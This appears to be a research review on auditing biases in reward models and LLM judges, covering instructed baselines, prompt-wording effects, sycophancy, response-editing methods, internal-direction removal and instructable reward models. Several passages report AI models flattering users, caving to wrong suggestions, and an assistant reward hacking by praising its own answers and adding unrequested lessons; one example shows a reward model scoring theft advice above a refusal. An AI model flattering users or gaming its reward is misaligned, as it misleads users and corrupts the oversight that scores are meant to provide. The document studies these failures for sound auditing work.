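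TradeoffBench uses simple tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. Each reply passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judges received a list showing which reply was better on each criterion and a rule for using it, so they did not have to read the replies. A reply wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each reply is better on something, the judge must answer "underdetermined". The rule explicitly forbids weights, priorities and majority votes.

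Six open-weight judges, running without step-by-step reasoning, applied the rule correctly to every pair in which one reply was better overall or the two were equal. But in the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, the share in which they named a winner ranged from 9 percent (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81 percent (GLM-4-9B). Some of these verdicts depended on which reply came first. The judges picked the same winner in both orders 577 times, always choosing the reply that was better on more criteria, which is the majority vote that the rule forbids.

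Reasoning almost eliminated this failure. In a separate test that covered every possible combination of results, three judges with reasoning switched on named a winner in only 2 of the 9,720 judgments that called for "underdetermined". They also got all 3,402 clear cases right, so they were not simply refusing to decide. Better judges can therefore overcome the failure to follow a plain rule.

A model cannot follow a rule that the instruction omits. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 pairs of replies on which the criteria conflicted, showing each pair in both orders. When the prompt included an explicit rule for trading off the criteria, the model never named a winner in the 400 judgments. Without that rule, it named a winner in 176 of them, and in 119 (29.8 percent of the 400) it did not state the premise that its choice required. In most of these verdicts,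 it had correctly identified which reply was better on each criterion. The format of the answer changed along with the instruction, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

A judge that has to produce a ranking, or a reward model that can only return a number, must weigh the criteria somehow, so naming a winner is not necessarily a mistake. But the weighting then looks like part of the standard, which is a problem for an auditor.

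### What "prioritize truth" leaves open

An instruction to prioritize truth over tact and brevity does not specify how much more weight truth should get. Suppose a correction scores one point higher than a flattering reply on accuracy and two points lower on tact. A reward model that weights the two qualities equally gives the correction a margin of 1 − 2 = −1. If the instruction leads the model to double the weight on accuracy, the margin becomes 2 − 2 = 0 and the instruction gap is 1. If the model quadruples the weight instead, the margin becomes 4 − 2 = +2 and the gap is 3. Both changes prioritize truth, but an auditor would report a gap three times as large in the second case, even though the model's ordinary scores, and any bias in them, are the same.

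Models differ in how much weight they give each attribute of a reply, as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and correctness. Even when two judges preferred different replies overall, they agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. Cao and colleagues then estimated how strongly each attribute influenced each judge's overall choice. The estimates were stable for any one judge but varied considerably between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

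An auditor who gave these judges the same instruction could therefore get different baselines. Agreement on attributes was also weaker for factual accuracy, which matters most in an audit for truthfulness. When two judges disagreed on which reply was better overall, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 percent of the time, so differences in how they assess accuracy add to the differences in how they weight attributes.

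An instruction that lists the relevant criteria does not settle how much weight a judge gives each one. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges to rate completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness before giving an overall verdict. The overall scores followed the style scores almost exactly and were only weakly related to conciseness. Cao and colleagues instead kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and learned the weights from examples labelled according to the desired standard. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. When both methods used the same six attributes, learned weights did better than a written list of criteria for three of four judges and about equally well for the fourth. For one small judge, the written list improved accuracy even though the judge's estimated weights moved further from the desired ones, so higher accuracy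 does not show that a judge has adopted the intended priorities.

Explicit weights are thus a good way to supply the missing trade-off, but learning them requires labels, which the instructed baseline was supposed to avoid. Cao and colleagues found that a few hundred labels per dataset brought most of the gain. An auditor could instead write down the weights, or a range for them, so that readers can see the assumption, and leave a pair undecided when the range does not determine a winner. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare AI replies on four criteria and then choose an overall winner. A strict rule, under which a reply wins only if it is worse on no criterion, decided 78.0 percent of the pairs. Allowing each criterion a weight between 0.20 and 0.40 raised this to 80.5 percent. The additional verdicts disagreed with the person's own choice 3.9 percent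 of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for the strict rule.

Even exact weights do not settle what the criteria mean. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe how a model given a term with several legitimate meanings settles on one of them. "Truth" is such a term. A reply about vegan diets might contain only accurate sentences about lower rates of heart disease but still leave the reader believing that the diet prevents it. A judge that checks each sentence would call this reply truthful, but one that considers the overall impression would not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful. They worry that a confident answer hides the choice, whereas a court or professional body that defines a term usually has to give reasons that others can contest.

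### How much the wording matters

An instruction's phrasing can also change the scores. Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers to predict verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. Some scored above 0.8 on standard measures of accuracy, even after adjustments for one verdict being more common. They found this for both medical criteria and criteria about research questions, but they describe it as an association and do not claim that the wording causes the verdicts.

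Paraphrasing the instruction gives more direct evidence, since the replies and the task stay the same. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five wordings of each grading instruction, across 12 datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 when an identical instruction was repeated. Across the five wordings, the models' average agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.47. Human annotators given the same varied instructions reached 0.80.

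Some of the wordings differ in meaning, which weakens the result a little. One uses "understandable" and another "clear and easy to comprehend", and a reply could easily be the first without being the second. But the people in the study saw the same differences and were far more consistent than the models. The models were most consistent when they checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) and least consistent when they rated the general quality of open-ended replies (0.28). A request for factual accuracy may therefore give a more stable baseline than a request for a "good" or "honest" reply, especially if the judge has evidence to check against.

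*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' scores shifted with the order of the grading levels and with the labels for the scores, such as numbers or letters. An LLM judge can also give different answers to the same prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items with two wordings each, points out that a simple comparison of wordings mixes this noise with the effect of the wording. An auditor who uses an LLM judge should therefore repeat one wording several times before comparing it with others. A trained reward model that returns a single number has little noise of this kind.

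Subasic and colleagues found that averaging over several wordings made the verdicts much more stable. If paraphrases shift a margin up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average shift over five paraphrases has a standard deviation of about 0.27. Subasic and colleagues also developed a selective version that achieved 86 percent of the improvement with about twice the compute of a single prompt, instead of five times. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) instead turns the written criteria into a fixed scoring specification before grading begins and adjusts the final scores afterwards. Its scores changed little when the researchers reworded or reordered the criteria.

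These methods remove the accidental effects of phrasing but not the choices that the instruction leaves to the judge. For example, none of five paraphrases of "prioritize truth" specifies how much tact to give up, so averaging the judge's results across them gives a steadier estimate of the judge's own choice.

### Telling a judge to ignore a bias

If a general instruction leaves a bias in place, an auditor might name the bias in the prompt. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. Their judges had to pick the correct answer from two when the wrong one had an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as greater length, neat formatting, confident language or a citation of a study that does not exist. The table shows how often three judges picked the correct answer under an ordinary prompt and under one that described the bias and told them to guard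 against it.

| Attraction of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |
| Confident language | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Greater length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Neat formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |

The warning helped a great deal with invented authority but hardly at all with length and formatting, where it slightly lowered accuracy in five of six cases. Claude and GPT-OSS had few such errors to correct, but Gemma still chose the longer, wrong answer about a quarter of the time after being warned about length. Here too, a small change after an instruction does not prove that the bias is small, although some of the remaining errors may reflect missing knowledge instead.

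Yin and colleagues had more success with length when they asked the judge to criticize its own verdict and then decide again, which raised Gemma's accuracy to 91.6 percent. Self-criticism improved on the ordinary prompt in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but it helped less than the warning did with invented authority. Claude initially got 106 invented-authority cases wrong. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-criticism corrected 28. In a typical failure, Claude identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false but still judged its original verdict to be unbiased.

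Self-criticism may miss biases that an auditor has not thought of. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias," it did as well on some biases as when the request named them. On length, however, accuracy rose only from 94.0 to 94.8 percent, compared with 98.6 percent when the request named the bias. Giving Claude a list of all seven biases in the study recovered most of the difference. Self-criticism also works only for judges that can write out their reasoning, which excludes ordinary reward models.

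The right warning also depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five models on pairs in which one reply was padded to nearly three times the length of the other without becoming better. The share of choices for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. An instruction to favour brevity would counter the bias in Llama and Gemini but worsen Claude's existing bias towards shorter replies. All five models preferred replies with headings, lists and other formatting to plain prose with the same content, by between 0.10 and 0.76.

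### Overcorrection

Attempts to remove a bias can reverse it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length biases in every reward model it tested, but several of the newer ones penalized long answers instead of rewarding them. It reports that attempts to reduce length bias can lead a reward model to prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

The equivalent error with sycophancy is rewarding a reply for contradicting the user even when the user is right. An audit that covers only misconceptions would miss this error.

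*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found related behavior in models that answer questions. It added an instruction against sycophancy to questions in which the user stated a false belief. With the instruction, some models abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistake less often, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, the instruction changed DeepSeek's answer from correct to uncertain in 21.8 percent of cases and Doubao's in 20.9 percent. Reasoning made these shifts less common but did not consistently prevent the models from adopting the user's wrong answer.

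Training can have a stronger effect than an instruction. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with the user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of these valid corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, accepted 64.8 to 79.6 percent while still resisting sycophancy, so reducing sycophancy does not have to make models reject as many valid corrections.

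Sycophancy may be hard to avoid completely. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compared how models respond to unsupported pressure and to genuine evidence. Methods that reduced yielding to pressure often made models worse at revising their answers in response to good evidence. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, though the amount of overlap varied between models and tasks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad similarly found that prompts against sycophancy also reduced trust in reliable sources.

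None of these studies of sycophancy had a reward model score other models' replies under an instruction, so they show that the instructed baseline may be sycophantic but not by how much. Gaebler and colleagues guarded against sycophancy with a penalty that applied equally to judgments that moved towards the user's wishes and away from them, which removes the incentive to contradict people for its own sake. An auditor could apply the same standard by checking whether the instructed scores favour the verdict a model reaches without knowing the user's opinion. This standard suits feedback on a poem, where the author's opinion is little evidence of its quality. Like the baseline in BASIL, it is too strict when the user has relevant knowledge.

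## Comparison with human labels, edited responses and model internals

To find shared biases that an instruction gap cannot reveal, auditors can edit the replies, ask people which reply is better, or look for the bias in the model's internal activity. These methods all take more work than adding a few sentences to a prompt, and their results do not always agree.

### Editing the replies

Suppose an auditor suspects that a reward model favours cheerful replies. The obvious test is to compare the average scores of cheerful and gloomy replies. But if the gloomy ones also contain more typos, a model that penalizes typos and ignores mood will appear to favour cheerfulness. Reber and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much the score changes when one feature of a reply changes and everything else stays the same:

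effect of the feature = average of [r(x, reply with the feature) − r(x, same reply without it)]

Usually only one of the two versions exists, so a language model has to write the other. In RATE, their procedure, it rewrites each reply twice:

1. Take a reply and note whether it has the feature.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the feature and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to reverse the feature again in the rewritten reply.
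4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
5. Average the differences over many replies.

The auditor doesn't use the original reply's score, because language models tidy a text as they rewrite it. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typos, even when they told it to change only one feature. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would count those corrections as part of the feature's effect. Both rewrites have had the same tidying, so its effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

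To test this, they chose a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. The reward model FsfairX gave one of these reviews the following scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite moved further from it.

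The cancellation assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption could easily fail for sycophancy. If a rewriter adds warmth when it makes a reply agree with the user and removes warmth when it makes one disagree, the two rewrites will differ in warmth as well as agreement. RATE would then attribute the effect of both to agreement.

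Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison of averages had shown. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of that comparison. They also tested a reward model from the company NCSOFT meant to correct biases in FsfairX, including length bias. It reduced length bias less than it had seemed to, and the correction may have led it to penalize complexity.

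### Changing the reply or changing the instruction

RATE changes the reply but not the prompt, while the instructed baseline changes the prompt but not the reply. Because RATE does not depend on the reward model following an instruction, it can detect a bias that an instruction would fail to remove. But RATE measures only whether an attribute affects the score, not whether it should. For example, a reward model that gives helpful replies two extra points is working as intended.

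The instructed baseline has an advantage over edited responses for qualities that nobody can edit in isolation. For example, correcting a false explanation of the sun's colour means replacing most of its sentences, which may also make it clearer or duller. Instructing the reward model to prioritize truth requires no changes to either the true or the false explanation.

An auditor could also combine the two methods. Suppose that padding a reply with empty sentences raises its score by 0.8 in ordinary use, and by 0.7 after an instruction to ignore length. Padding should have no effect on a model that ignores length, so the remaining 0.7 is a bias shared by both conditions. The edited pair reveals this shared bias, while the 0.1 difference between conditions could make the bias look small. This works only for features that should not affect the score. To measure bias in how a model scores a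 feature that should have some effect, such as warmth, the auditor again needs an outside reference.

### Asking people

Bharadwaj and colleagues took that reference from human judgments of edited pairs. They used RATE to produce replies that differed in length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, and collected judgments on 100 pairs for each feature. The sycophancy questions all expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid workers judged the pairs for four features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because most of those questions required knowledge of language processing research.

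They compared these majorities with the choices of four open reward models and three LLM judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases on average. They chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people. Without human labels, a model that picks the jargon-heavy reply about half the time would look neutral, although people pick it only a fifth of the time. An instruction to avoid jargon would probably lower the 47.5 percent, but would not show how low it should be.

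In the sycophancy tests, LLM judges chose the more flattering reply about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 percent of the pairs, because reward models and people favoured flattery on different pairs. Two raters who each independently picked the flattering reply half the time would disagree on 50 percent.

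The human labels may be part of the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement among the three workers, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement on sycophancy was 74.1 percent. Three workers choosing at random between two replies would average 75 percent, since they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. The even split between flattering and plain replies may therefore mean that the workers had no consistent preference, in which case no model could match their labels closely. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7 percent) and vagueness (85.7 percent).

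#### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then used edited replies to correct the reward models. They took preference pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, such as jargon, rewrote the rejected reply to add it, and kept the original label. Models trained on these pairs learn that adding the feature does not make a worse reply better. The training reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench.

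Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points respectively. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either feature more than people did. However, with only 100 pairs per feature, the changes for length, structure and sycophancy could all be due to chance.

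### When people share the bias

The reward models came closest to human labels on structure. They chose the more structured reply 89.5 percent of the time, and people chose it almost as often. That preference is right if lists make these answers more useful, but if they only make answers look more thorough, people and models share a bias that comparison with human labels cannot reveal.

The four models probably learned this preference from their training data, in which labellers chose the structured reply in 65.5 percent of the pairs where only one reply had that structure. Comparing a model with the human majority can show where it departs from the people it learned from, but not where those people were wrong. An instructed baseline can sometimes show where they were wrong. If asking a model to judge content alone reduces its preference for lists, the auditor has found a preference worth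 examining, even though most people share it.

Adding labellers helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. In the Claude 2 study, a majority of five crowd-workers was more accurate than the average worker. But if a persuasive falsehood leaves each person with a 40 percent chance of choosing the true reply, a majority of three independent voters chooses it 35 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2 percent. For claims like these, a few people with time to check the facts are a better reference than a large crowd.

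### Removing a direction inside the model

The internal state from which a reward model computes its score is a vector, or long list of numbers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a bias and then remove it. To find the direction for length, they average the internal states for long solutions to school mathematics problems and subtract the average for short solutions to the same problems. After scaling the result to length one, they have a direction p. They then replace each internal state h with

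h − (p · h) p

Here p · h is the state's component along p, which is zero in the new state. If the final layer computes the score as w · h plus a constant, removing this component lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p). The score changes a lot only if the reply shows the feature strongly and the final layer gives that direction a large weight.

This worked well for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, chose a correct solution over a wrong one 81.2 percent of the time. When the correct solution was nearly three times as long, this fell to 56.2 percent, and removing the length direction brought it back to 75.5 percent. An older model, DeBERTa, had the opposite problem. It chose correct solutions of ordinary length 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing, but verbose ones 83.7 percent of the time. Removing the length direction lowered the second figure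 to 46.6 percent, so DeBERTa's high score on verbose solutions had come from a preference for length.

The method also worked for hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across five reward models, and removing the hedging direction nearly eliminated this drop.

#### Caving and being helped

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues gave the reward models questions with several possible answers and checked which answer scored highest. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, and rescored the answers. The cave rate is the percentage of initially correct answers that change to the user's suggestion when that suggestion is wrong. The help rate is the percentage of initially wrong answers that change to the right answer when the user suggests it. A good reward model should have a low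 cave rate but still benefit from correct suggestions.

The table shows four of the 20 combinations of model and question set, before and after removing a direction for agreement with the user. BigBench contains varied reasoning tasks, MMLU contains academic questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics.

| Reward model and questions | Cave rate | Help rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, BigBench | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
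| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, MMLU | 23.9% → 22.3% | 43.4% → 38.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

The cave rate fell in 17 of the 20 combinations, but the help rate fell in 18, often by more. In the last row of the table, the model became worse on both measures. The intervention mostly made the models less responsive to users, whether or not the users were right. Someone who saw only the cave rates would wrongly conclude that it had mostly reduced sycophancy.

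The way Fein and colleagues found the direction helps explain this. They compared replies that agreed with the user to replies that did not, so the direction represents agreement in general. They also trained classifiers on the models' internal states to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement, and none could do so cleanly. By contrast, a classifier could separate long from short replies almost perfectly in several models, and removing one direction usually reduced its accuracy to little better than guessing.

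An instruction has the advantage that it can state a condition, such as correcting the user only when the user is wrong. But a reward model may not be able to apply that condition, since prompts against sycophancy also made chat models trust reliable sources less. Working on the model's internals does not require it to understand or obey an instruction, but the auditor needs access to its weights.

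#### Choosing corrections for each dataset

*BiasReducer* extends this approach to several features at once, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It learns to recognize each feature from natural differences between replies and from edited versions. For each feature, it then finds a direction C in which the internal state tends to move as the feature becomes stronger, and adjusts the weights w of the final layer:

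new w = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C

At λ = 1, moving the internal state along C no longer changes the score. The method sets λ separately for each feature, choosing the value that changes the scores most while only slightly reducing accuracy on preference data. It needs no preference labels for a new dataset. It ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each correction would change the scores, then applies the top-ranked corrections.

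Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on a set of human choices built around conflicts of style, where accuracy rose from 32.8 to 50.8 percent. The models no longer strongly favoured the wrong reply on this set, but they did little better than guessing.

The automatic ranking also assumes that dependence on a listed feature is a fault. If the longer replies in a dataset are more complete, the scores may vary with length for a good reason, and a method without preference labels can't detect this. An instruction that describes a good answer could supply the missing information.

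The sycophancy results seem to contradict those of Fein and colleagues. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B against a corrected reward model, Claude Sonnet 5 gave it an average sycophancy rating of 0.03, compared with 0.11 under the original reward model, and the quality of its replies stayed the same. But the corrected model included changes for several features, so the sycophancy correction may not explain the whole difference. The reported training results also include no equivalent of the help rate, so the assistant may have become less responsive to users who are right.

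### Biases that nobody named

The edits and internal directions described so far, like an instruction that names its target, start with a bias that the auditor already suspects. In 2026, several groups tried to automate the search for biases to test.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) starts by showing several replies to the same prompt, with their scores, to a language model, which proposes features that appear more often in the high-scoring replies. Other language models edit replies to add or remove each feature. The reward model scores both versions, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares them. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but the judge usually prefers the version without it. The first language model then writes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats.

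They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on RewardBench 2, using 20 conversation topics. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words, which an auditor would probably not have thought to write an instruction about. The search had started from a sampled reply that contained a typo. The first candidate, spelling errors, lowered scores, but two rounds later the search reached extra spacing, which raised them.

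A more serious problem appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. Adding specific false details to the response raised its score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that margin corresponds to a 93 percent chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the version with false details only 15.6 percent of the time.

A broad instruction might have exposed this second bias without anyone having named it. If a reward model can detect that the details are invented, an instruction to prioritize truth should lower the scores of replies that contain them. An auditor could sort a large collection of pairs by instruction gap and look for features shared by the pairs with the largest gaps. This method would find only biases that conflict with the instruction and that the instruction can correct, so it would miss the triple spaces unless the instruction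 also covered presentation.

The automated search can also miss biases, because it relies on the judge. The LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly preferred flattering replies. If a judge and a reward model both favour some form of flattery, that flattery fails the second half of the definition and is not listed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable enough. This is plausible for triple spaces but less so for sycophancy.

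*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a reward model rewards without needing a judge's preference. It trains a language model to explain why one reply scored higher than another, then checks each explanation with two edits. Adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring reply should raise its score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring reply should lower its score. After the explainer was trained on the results of such edits, 38 to 48 percent of its explanations passed both checks, compared with 35 to 38 percent of GPT-4o's. Most explanations from both systems therefore failed at least one check, so a plausible account of a reward model's preferences needs testing before anyone acts on it.

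From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspicious features, including restating the user's situation and feelings without adding anything, and adding precise-looking confidence ranges. The restating is close to flattery, but an auditor looking for agreement with false beliefs would probably not have named it. The confidence ranges contrast with the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in other reward models. A reply may lose points for saying "I'm not sure" but gain some for "80–90% confidence", whether or not anyone has calculated the range.

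*BiasScope* (2026) looks for unknown biases in LLM judges by altering the replies they compare and having a second model analyze the judges' explanations of their mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model's own scores to guide the search for its failures. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for patterns that distinguish preferred from rejected replies, and found length, formatting and apologetic refusals without looking for them specifically. This search did not involve a reward model, so the patterns are properties of the benchmark, but they matter to an auditor because a model could use them to score well for the wrong reasons.

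Some biases may come from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that ten open reward models differed along several dimensions of human values, and traced these differences to the language models they were built from. The instructed and ordinary versions of a reward model are built from the same language model, so they may share all of these biases. Comparing reward models built from different language models would be a better way to find them.

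### Different verdicts on the same bias

The methods appear to contradict one another on length. RATE suggests that much of the bias is an artifact, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models choose longer replies far more often than people do, and Fein and colleagues found that newer models penalize length. The studies tested different models, and lengthening a mathematical solution to 477 words is a more drastic edit than lengthening an answer to an everyday question. They also measured bias against different standards. If length should have no effect, a model that chooses the longer reply 60.1 percent of the time has a mild bias toward length, and the human majority, which chose it 33.7 percent of the time, has a larger bias against length. If people set the standard, the model chooses the longer reply 26 percentage points too often.

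Results on sycophancy depend heavily on which kind is tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues made replies more agreeable by having them validate the user's view and echo their language, and their reward models favoured these replies no more than people did. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models would accept a wrong answer from the user, and the average rates of acceptance ranged from 24 to 63 percent. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. The instruction "do not flatter the user" fits the first test better, while "judge only whether the answer is correct" fits the second.

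The results of attempts to correct sycophancy are more consistent, as most had little success. Retraining on edited pairs did not clearly reduce disagreement with people, and removing a direction eliminated good suggestions along with bad ones. He et al. also retrained three reward models on replies containing the features they had found. Accuracy on a sycophancy test rose from 68.6 to 72.4 percent for one model and from 77.6 to 78.6 percent for another, but fell from 79.5 to 77.1 percent for the third.

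None of these studies rescored its replies under an instruction, so there is no direct comparison between an instructed baseline and the other methods. Bharadwaj and colleagues have released their data, and anyone can download the four reward models, so the experiment would be easy to run. Fein and colleagues' questions would make an even better test because they have known answers. An auditor could add an instruction to judge only correctness, then measure the cave and help rates again. If the cave rate fell by as much as it did when Fein and colleagues removed a direction, but the help rate fell by less, the instruction would have separated good agreement from bad in a way that their intervention could not.

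## Reward models built to follow written principles

Most reward models learn from comparisons that come without instructions, so there is little reason to expect them to follow instructions reliably. Several groups have therefore trained reward models that take a written principle as part of their input. Such a model might be a better baseline than an ordinary reward model with an instruction added to its prompt. But a model can score well on standard benchmarks without following unfamiliar principles, and one that does follow them does not always produce a better assistant. A baseline depends mostly on how well the model follows principles, which developers measure less often than benchmark scores or the quality of the resulting assistant.

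### From labelling data to reading principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, used written principles to label data. A language model compared two replies against a principle, such as avoiding harm, and chose the one that fitted it better. A reward model then learned from these choices. Its input did not include the principles, so changing its standard required relabelling the data and training it again.

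Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, moved the principles into the reward model's input. They called the result an "instructable" reward model and made its training data as follows:

1. A language model writes two replies to a prompt.
2. The same model judges which reply better fits each principle, and the difference in log-probability between its two possible answers measures how strongly it prefers one.
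3. The researchers draw a random set of principles and turn some into their opposites. The opposite of conciseness, for example, tells the assistant to avoid answering directly.
4. The principle with the strongest preference decides which reply counts as better.
5. The reward model learns to predict that choice from the prompt, the replies and the principles.

Suppose conciseness favours reply A by 0.4 and honesty favours reply B by 1.1. Reply B wins, but if the list contains the opposite of honesty, reply A wins. The same two replies can therefore appear with opposite labels, and the model has to use the principles to predict them. Pitis and colleagues later built their reversal pairs on the same idea. But only one principle decides each label, so the model gets little training in balancing several, which it needs when an auditor writes out a full default that includes accuracy, kindness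 and brevity.

### Changing the principles during training

An assistant can learn to raise its score without improving its replies, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers usually respond by collecting new human comparisons and updating the reward model, as Meta did weekly while training LLaMA 2. Sun and colleagues instead kept the same reward model and added principles to its input. In early runs, their assistant learned to give general advice instead of a solution, praise its own answers, and add unrequested lessons, such as further examples after a math solution. They wrote one principle against each behavior and included all three for the rest of the work.

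They also directly tested the principle against self-praise. They took pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF dataset and added a one-sentence claim that the reply was helpful, accurate and safe. The results only make sense if they added it to the worse reply in each pair.

| Reward model | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Instructable, with helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
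| Instructable, with a rule against self-praise | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The new rule worked without retraining, as rules for an instructed baseline must. But until the researchers added it, self-praise caused errors in the instructable model far more often than in the ordinary one. A model trained to check replies against principles may treat a reply's claim to have met them as evidence that it did.

The 89.8 percent is also too high. A model that ignored the added sentence would have scored about 70 percent, as this model did on the ordinary pairs. This model apparently penalized the sentence, which raised its accuracy because the sentence always appeared in the worse reply. The same penalty could make a good reply with one boastful sentence score below a poor reply without one. An auditor who used these scores as a baseline would overstate how much the ordinary model rewards self-praise.

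### How RewardAnything works

Sun and colleagues released their assistant but not the reward model, so other researchers could not test how well it followed new principles. *RewardAnything*, from a team at Peking University, WeChat AI and other institutions, presented a downloadable alternative in June 2025. The model takes a principle, a prompt and a list of replies. It writes out its reasoning, then scores each reply from 1 to 5 and ranks the list.

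In one of the team's examples, the principle asks for gentle teasing and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. A playful reply that discourages theft scores 5, and another that suggests legal alternatives scores 4. A reply that jokes and then lists tools for the job scores 2, and a serious refusal that offers legal alternatives scores 1. The model's final ranking contradicts these scores by putting the list of tools last, below the refusal. Few people would want to train an assistant on scores that favour advice on theft over a refusal. A baseline whose scores follow one instruction this literally can be worse than the ordinary scores on everything the instruction leaves out.

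Unlike with Bradley–Terry scores, a two-point difference on the 1-to-5 scale also does not correspond to a fixed probability that one reply is preferred over another, and a reply's score may depend on the other replies in the list. An auditor can compare RewardAnything's rankings with those of another reward model but should not subtract one model's score margins from the other's.

The team started from Qwen3-8B, a general language model, and wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They trained the model on 150 of these principles and about 4,000 lists of replies, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. Four LLM judges scored and ranked the replies in each list, and an algorithm merged their judgments into a reference ranking.

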